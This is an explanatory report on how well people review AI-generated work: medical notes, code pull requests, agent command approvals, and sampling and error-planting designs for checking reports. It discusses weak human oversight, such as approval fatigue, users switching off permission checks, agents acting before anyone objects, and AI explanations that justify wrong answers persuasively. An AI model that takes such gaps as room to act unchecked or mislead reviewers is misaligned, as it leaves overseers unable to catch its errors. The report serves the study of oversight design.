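The doctors' review cut the clinically significant errors by about half, from 41 to 21, but the other errors by only about a quarter, which suggests that doctors concentrated on what mattered. However, the transcriptionists had already removed 427 clinically significant errors, more than 95 percent of the total removed in the two steps.

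*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI documentation, rightly cites the fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent as evidence that human review of drafts makes a meaningful difference. Most of that fall came from a specialist whose whole job was to correct the text, rather than from the doctor's signature. The Davis doctors received the AI's drafts without that step, so a hospital with a similar system can't assume the same reduction from its doctors' signatures.

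The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who saw only the errors that a professional had missed. They might have caught a larger share in an uncorrected draft. They may also have read less closely because they knew someone had already checked the text. The transcriptionists worked from the recording, while the doctors had to rely more on memory. Half of the doctors signed more than 23 hours after the text came back, and one took 146 days.

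Some signed notes contained unusually direct evidence of poor review. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a marked blank for the doctor to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found that 16 signed notes still had such blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Readers can't tell from a correct sentence whether the doctor read it, but a doctor who read a line with a blank in it would probably have noticed. The blanks therefore worked much like planted errors, though unintentionally. A few doctors may have seen the blank but been unable to remember the word.

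Other mistakes gave the reader no such warning. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed". The instruction still made sense without it, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor who signed it put the abbreviation back.

Many of the software's other errors were obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". Errors in AI-written notes are more likely to make sense, so doctors today may catch a smaller share of errors than doctors did in 2016.

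### A company that doubled its code output

Software developers usually propose a change to a product through a pull request, a bundle of edits that a colleague can read, comment on and approve. The approved request is then merged, or added to the product. One approval covers every line, so it is a bundled sign-off. The software that manages pull requests records each comment and approval, so researchers can follow review over several years.

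*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly.

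Review changed much more than the revert rate did.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

Across the company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, which fits Naito's inequality on reviewer capacity. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. Because the total had also tripled, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

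Pull requests that received a comment from a colleague also remained slow. In 2026, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 73 hours from start to finish, compared with about 63 hours before the rise in volume. The company kept up by sending fewer pull requests through this kind of review. Near the end of the study, it began letting AI approve some pull requests automatically.

A colleague who approves 12 lines of code without comment may have read them and found nothing wrong. But reviewers had more pull requests to read, and the median length grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they probably didn't read all of the code as closely as before.

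Reviewers had begun to scrutinize all code less, and they don't seem to have singled out AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-labeled ones were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9 percent more human comments.

The decline in coverage may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. In these organizations, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use.

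However, comments became much sparser at these organizations too. By June 2026, AI-assisted pull requests received 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines as pull requests had in early 2024, and other pull requests received 46 percent as many. Wordier code could explain part of this drop, because making the same number of comments on twice as many lines halves the rate. Some of the other pull requests probably contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect.

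### What a steady revert rate can show

The company's steady revert rate is the best evidence that thinner review did no harm. But developers revert a change only if it is faulty, someone notices the fault, and they decide to undo the change instead of patching it. In symbols,

R = f × n × u

where R is the share of changes that developers revert, f is the share that are faulty, n is the share of faulty changes that someone notices, and u is the share of those that developers undo.

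Suppose 5 percent of changes are faulty, people notice 80 percent of the faulty ones, and developers revert half of those. The revert rate is then 2 percent of all changes. If the faulty share doubled to 10 percent and people noticed only 40 percent of the faults, the revert rate would still be 2 percent. This could happen if developers read less of the code, because they may be slower to recognize that it is misbehaving. A security hole can also go unnoticed for years.

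He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They reasonably treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. People notice code that crashes the product even if it was barely reviewed, so reverts should have risen if thinner review had let through many more such faults.

Their other figures are mixed. In the two weeks after merging AI-labeled code, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. But the researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while all pull requests grew only 1.8-fold. The data can't show whether the developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Reverts per developer also grew 1.4-fold, which is slower than output grew, but the effect on customers depends on the total number of failures.

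Even if quality held up, human review may not be the reason. The AI may have written sound code, or the AI reviewers may have caught most of the faults. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell by almost half without any rise in the revert rate, so perhaps many of the earlier comments had not prevented reverts.

Defenders of the single sign-off could fairly use this as evidence that a company can do less human review without an obvious loss of quality. It isn't evidence that humans reviewed the work, since about a third of this company's pull requests were getting no human review by the end of the study. Likewise, the manager's company could have an excellent record of accurate reports and still mislead a client by saying that a person had checked each one.

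### What reviewers of AI-written code look at

Counts of comments and approvals don't show what the reviewer read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All used AI agents, which can plan a task, edit files and run tests with little supervision. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterward.

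Many used shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, which is like approving a report after reading only its outline. Others skimmed the agent's summary or its function names. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function, but probably not a calculation error in the code.

Several developers relied on tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Tests are better evidence than a plan because they check what the code does, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include. One developer argued that if humans took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would have to look at the code. That could be sound if the tests covered everything important, including security. The human sign-off would then apply to the tests, and the company should describe it that way.

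Developers also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." In a reading-time log, this would probably look like a thorough review, but a reviewer so new to the language may miss errors in code that looks right.

Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues made decisions that depended on that developer knowing how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where mistakes mattered less. Two developers complained that they had to review the code again whenever an agent fixed a problem, because the fix might have changed something elsewhere. Version binding would make this extra review work explicit.

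Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced, frequent users, who mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews help show how people review, but 17 people are too few to establish how common each habit is.

Reviewers also increasingly use AI to read code for them. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. The survey also found that 89 percent checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. But if an AI summary omits a line that exposes customer records, the reviewer may never look at that line.

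### Approving an AI agent's commands

Agents can also ask the user for permission before they act, for example before deleting a folder. Each request covers a single command, unlike one approval of a whole document. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent.

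Most commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

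Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But low stakes can't easily explain why they did worse later on, because the stakes were the same throughout. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The decline fits that description, unless the testers with the longest sessions were less careful to begin with.

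Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had turned permission checks off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for commands of this kind. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in about 20 percent of sessions, new users let the agent run throughout without asking permission, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Skipping the requests resembles Llewellyn's blanket assent, because the user agrees in advance to commands they haven't seen. But a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable contract term years later, whereas a command may have deleted files before anyone objects.

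The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. A plan is easier to have an opinion about than a line of code, and users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users detect errors. But it does suggest that people who approve almost every command are willing to say no. They may find it easier to judge one plan than the two-hundredth command of the day.

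## How much must be checked, and which review designs get it checked

A manager with 60 AI-written statements to review has to decide how many to check. Workplace records don't provide the answer, because nobody knew how many errors the documents in them contained. But if a company has estimated how often its AI system is wrong and how many errors its managers catch, it can calculate what a given amount of checking achieves. The inputs below for the manager's report are illustrative, not measured.

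### What partial checking leaves behind

Suppose each of the 60 statements has a 3 percent chance of being false, independently of the others. The report then contains 1.8 false statements on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 84%

Suppose also that the manager takes four minutes to check a statement against its source, catches 80 percent of the false ones among those checked, and corrects them. A checked statement then has a 0.6 percent chance of still being false. If the manager checks k statements, the chance that at least one false statement remains in the report is

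1 − 0.994ᵏ × 0.97⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

| Statements checked | Time | False statements left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.8 | 84% |
| 10 | 40 minutes | 1.6 | 79% |
| 30 | 2 hours | 1.1 | 67% |
| 60 | 4 hours | 0.4 | 30% |

Checking ten statements takes 40 minutes and barely reduces the chance that the report contains an error, because the other 50 still contain 1.5 errors on average. The second 30 checks reduce that chance about twice as much as the first 30. A company that just wants fewer errors benefits equally from every check, but one that promises an error-free report gets most of the benefit only near the end.

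The share of errors a reviewer catches matters as much as the number of statements checked. If the manager caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors who edited AI-drafted messages did, checking all 60 statements would still leave a 70 percent chance that at least one error remained.

The results also depend on the errors being independent. An average of 1.8 false statements per report could also arise if 10 percent of reports had 18 each and the rest had none. A random sample of ten statements from one of those flawed reports would include at least one false statement 98 percent of the time. A quick sample therefore usually catches a report with many errors but often misses one or two isolated ones.

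### What the approval tells the client

The client sees only that the manager approved the report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the client should learn from that. If a is the share of error-free reports that the manager approves and b is the share of flawed reports that the manager approves, then

P(error-free, given approval) = 0.16a ÷ (0.16a + 0.84b)

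Suppose the manager approves 99 percent of error-free reports and 90 percent of flawed ones. Approval then raises the chance that a report is error-free from 16 to 17 percent. If the manager approves only 30 percent of flawed reports, the chance rises to 39 percent. The manager would then send back more than half of all reports, and the reports the client received would still be more likely than not to be flawed. For the client to be 95 percent sure that an approved report is error-free, the manager could approve at most about 1 percent of flawed reports.

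The formula applies to a manager who can only accept or reject. A manager who corrects errors can do better. In the table, one who checks all 60 statements has a 70 percent chance of ending up with an error-free report.

A more accurate AI system would also help. If each statement had only a 0.1 percent chance of being false, 94 percent of reports would be error-free before anyone reviewed them. Among reports approved by the manager who approves 90 percent of flawed ones, 95 percent would be error-free. The client could reasonably trust such a report, but almost entirely because of the AI system. The company should therefore give the client the system's measured error rate, since the manager's approval adds so little assurance.

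### Sampling, as auditors do it

The best defense of approving a whole document at once is that people can judge a whole from a sample, as financial auditors routinely do. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, auditors may test only some of a company's transactions and draw a conclusion about all of them, provided that every transaction had a chance of being picked. They must also investigate the cause of any error they find. A manager who checked a random sample this way could honestly sign for statements that nobody had checked.

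If 3 percent of the statements are false, the manager has to check 99 to have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one false statement (the chance in n checks is 1 − 0.97ⁿ). If the manager recognizes only 80 percent of the false statements, a 95 percent chance of catching one takes 124 checks. The report has only 60 statements, so the company would have to sample across many reports. With 20 reports a month, 99 checks would take under seven hours, compared with 80 hours for checking all 1,200 statements.

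If all 99 statements are true, the company can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3 percent. At a rate just below 3 percent, most 60-statement reports would still contain an error. To show with the same confidence that no more than one report in 20 contains an error, the company would need about 3,500 consecutive error-free checks. Sampling can therefore support a claim about the company's reports in general with far fewer checks than it needs to support a claim about a particular client's report. This matters less to auditors, who accept some misstatement in a set of accounts as long as it is too small to mislead anyone.

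Sampling is a poor way to catch rare, serious errors. If one of the 60 statements, such as a wrong drug dose, could cause harm, a random sample of ten will miss it five times out of six. Auditors commonly deal with this by examining the largest transactions individually. The manager could likewise check every statement that might do serious damage and sample the rest.

A company can miss clustered errors if it samples too few reports. Suppose the AI system used the wrong data set for one report in 20, making 36 of the 60 statements in each affected report false, and got everything else right. The average error rate is still 3 percent. If the company takes its 99 checks from 99 different reports, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false statement. If it takes them all from two reports, there is a 90 percent chance that both reports are sound and it finds nothing.

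A sample from one AI system or kind of work is also little evidence about another. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* points out that a narrow tool, such as a face-matching system, does the same task everywhere, so its accuracy in one place is informative about its accuracy in another. A general-purpose system attempts whatever its user describes. A company that found few errors in its reports on hospitals shouldn't assume the same of its reports on tax law, and it should start counting errors again when it changes the model.

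Nor does a sample of statements reveal what the report leaves out, so someone still has to judge it as a whole.

### Making reviewers think first

The calculations assumed that the manager catches 80 percent of errors, which is generous for someone who isn't looking for them. One way to raise the catch rate is cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts people and makes them think before they can accept a machine's answer. Medicine and aviation used the idea first, for example in checklists.

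In a 2021 experiment on nutritional choices, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that held back the AI's advice, for instance until people had committed to their own answer. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI explained its recommendation. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that the designs that worked best also tended to be the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

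Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to help people rely on AI appropriately, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions as having a positive effect, and showing people the AI's uncertainty as having none. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

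Ghosh and colleagues ran the trial closest to the manager's task. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan. Another had to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. It did significantly better than the group that considered changed steps, but not significantly better than the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the control group to judge the drafts correctly. The trial therefore gives a company little reason to add either exercise. Participants found the question about changed steps more helpful,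 but the group that considered it overlooked the most errors, so managers' preferences may be a bad guide to which design works.

There is better evidence for having people form their own judgment before they see the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Both laypeople and physicians deferred to the AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

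People who defer less to an AI don't always make fewer mistakes. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI system that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's only if it differed. Their final answers were right 93.2 percent of the time, not significantly more often than when they saw the advice alongside the photographs.

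People who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted wrong advice in 0.9 percent of decisions, compared with 2.1 percent for people who saw the advice from the start. But in another 1.9 percent of decisions, the person and the AI had independently made the same mistake, so the software had no disagreement to show. Counting both kinds of error, people who answered first agreed with the AI's mistakes slightly more often. A process that sends only disagreements to a human will always miss the errors that the human and the AI share.

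The manager can't form an independent view of 60 facts without doing the research, but before opening the report they could write down the conclusion they expect and the studies they expect it to cite. That might help them notice if an expected study is missing. Similarly, DocuEval, a tool for evaluating documents, requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before it shows the AI's beside it, with the differences highlighted (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025, *DOCUEVAL*). Zhang, Lu and Zhu demonstrate the tool on one research paper but don't test whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

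The AI's opinion has to be independent too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, the researchers told the AI to analyze each case before considering the clinician's answer, but transcripts suggested that it didn't keep its analysis separate from that answer. It would be safer to generate the AI's analysis before giving it the human's.

### Source passages and warning flags

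Another approach is to make each check easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three passages that best matched the answer, and one had an AI-written explanation.

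Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted an answer and how often its judgments were right. The last column shows the approximate share of wrong answers each group caught, calculated from these two averages and the 30 percent of answers that were wrong.

| Support | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
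| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 41% |

The passages cut review time by more than a quarter without a significant loss of accuracy. The AI explanations cut it further, but people who read them missed more than half of the wrong answers while feeling as confident as everyone else. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, because most of the answers were correct and they accepted nearly all of those. A company that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy could easily overlook the missed errors.

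The researchers had asked the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. On answers that combined several facts, people with the full article did somewhat better than people with only the passages, though the difference was not significant. A passage can support a 12 percent drop in readmissions while the sentence limiting that drop to patients under 50 is on another page. The manager's software should therefore show the passage and link to the full study.

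If the same saving applied to the manager's report, passages would cut the four-hour check by a little over an hour, which is useful but still leaves nearly three hours of work.

A company could also direct the manager's attention to particular statements. Marking everything the AI wrote had mixed effects in the code review experiments, and it wouldn't help the manager choose among 60 AI-written statements, but flagging the doubtful ones might. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such flags in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial's design had two parts, a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy and, for each case, a rating with a red, amber or green light, based on the average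 of three other models' assessments.

Physicians who received both the lights and the accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be large or almost nothing, and the trial can't separate their effects. A green light on a false statement may also discourage the manager from checking it.

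### Separate approvals and routine planted errors

There is little evidence on whether approving items separately makes people check more carefully. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes with a tool that drafts reviews of research and pauses at certain points until the user approves. Afterward, 35 percent reported high trust in AI summaries without additional human checking. People who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more. The study surveyed participants after a short trial, so it doesn't show what they would do with a real review.

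None of these trials compared one approval with separate approvals of the same document. Testers reviewing AI agents' commands refused fewer dangerous ones after they had answered dozens of requests, which is discouraging for separate approvals. Islam and colleagues suggest that designers explicitly choose how much verification a checkpoint requires. A checkpoint that required the manager to highlight the supporting passage in the source would be harder to satisfy without opening the source.

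Many airports use a different method to keep screeners alert, called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Real weapons in luggage are rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when only 2 percent of images contain one than when half do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the method makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and lets airports measure their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

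Laboratory tests suggest that planting known targets can improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched screens of similar shapes for a rare letter. In one experiment with 32 students, adding screens with known targets raised the share of the other targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at shapes resembling the planted targets, but didn't look at more shapes.

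When every planted target was of one type, the students' improvement did not extend to the other type. A company that planted only invented citations might train its managers to notice those but not real studies that the AI had misread. To avoid this, it would need to plant several kinds of error, including omissions. The students were also looking for letters on a screen, which are much easier to recognize than false statements about a study.

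Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to solve the problem of rare targets in earlier research, including making people wait before they can answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at yet. The failure of forced waiting is more evidence against putting a minimum reading time on the manager's approval button.

Planting errors could become more useful as AI systems improve. At a 3 percent error rate, the manager's report contains 1.8 real errors on average. At 0.1 percent, only about one report in 17 would contain one, and the manager might stop expecting any. One planted error in each report would give the manager something to find. After the manager clicks "approve", the software could point out the planted error, as an airport's screening system does after the screener responds, and hold the report until the error is removed.

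### Whether checking everything cancels the savings

Checking every statement can use up some or all of the time AI saves, depending on how long each statement takes to check. If an analyst would need 15 minutes to research and write each of the 60 statements, the work would take 15 hours without AI. Checking AI-written versions at four minutes each would still save the company 11 hours, but at 15 minutes each it would save nothing.

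Checking a figure against a named table is much faster than finding the table, but a reviewer checking the claim that no later study contradicts a finding must do the same search as the writer. The effort saved also affects how well people check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which AI explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A company could therefore let AI draft the statements that are quick to check and have its analysts write the others.

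Even quick checks may not be worth their cost. At $150 an hour, a four-minute check costs $10 and the full check costs $600. The full check finds 1.44 false statements on average, so finding each one costs about $417. That is worth paying if a false statement could lead a client to close a program, but not if it only gets a minor date wrong. If the system made a tenth as many mistakes, finding each one would cost over $4,000. Better AI therefore weakens the case for checking everything, except where one error can do great harm.

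AI can also do some of the checking. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers against evidence. In its study of 36 papers, human reviewers found an average of 9.4 problems per paper with the system and 5.6 without it, and they took 74.1 percent less time with it. If reviewers saved as much time on the manager's report, four hours would shrink to about one. The study's counts don't give a detection rate, though, because they don't show how many problems the papers contained.

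For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A company could therefore use several AI checkers to look for false statements and have its human reviewers focus more on missing information.

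Suppose a checker that catches 71 percent of errors flags ten of the 60 statements, and the manager spends 40 minutes on those ten, again catching 80 percent of the false ones. The chance that the report still contains an error falls to 54 percent, compared with 79 percent if the manager picks ten at random. If the manager then also checks all 60, it falls to about 14 percent. The 14 percent figure optimistically assumes that errors missed by one check are no harder than others for the next check to catch. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and reviewing 40 sound statements flagged by mistake would use up much of the time the checker was meant to save.

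Naito objects to having AI verify AI because someone must then verify the verifier, and a person who relies on an untested one certifies work that nobody reviewed. The objection is a good reason to test AI checkers, and planting errors for them to find is a practical way to do it. But even a tested checker is not a human reviewer, so if the manager looked at only ten flagged statements, the company should tell the client that software screened the other 50.

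### Limiting what comes in

Naito would rather control how much material reaches reviewers. There is some evidence from patent examination that reviewers are less thorough when they have less time for each item. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

A manager with 12 hours a week for checking can fully check three reports. If the company produces five and the manager divides the time equally, each gets 36 checks instead of 60, and the chance that a report still contains an error rises from 30 to 61 percent. If the manager checks only three, the other two must wait, go to another reviewer, or reach the client with a clear notice that nobody has checked them.

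Some institutions already limit submissions. In 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that hadn't passed peer review, after a surge that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026, it limited each person to two submissions a month. People can get around a cap on the number of documents by making each one longer, so Naito proposes limits based on features that software can count, such as pages, claims and references. The manager's company could set its limit at 180 statements a week, however many reports they are spread across.

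Limits make some people wait, including those with urgent, sound documents. Naito suggests letting people exceed the cap if they accept a waiting period tied to their identity, but acknowledges that this raises privacy problems and burdens people unequally. In a simulation based on assumed figures, reviewers became overloaded a median of three years later under the proposal than they did when review capacity was simply increased. Most of the simulated cases lost that advantage if the limit's effect on workload faded within about six years.

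A company that bought its AI system so it could sell five reports a week instead of three also has a reason to resist any limit.
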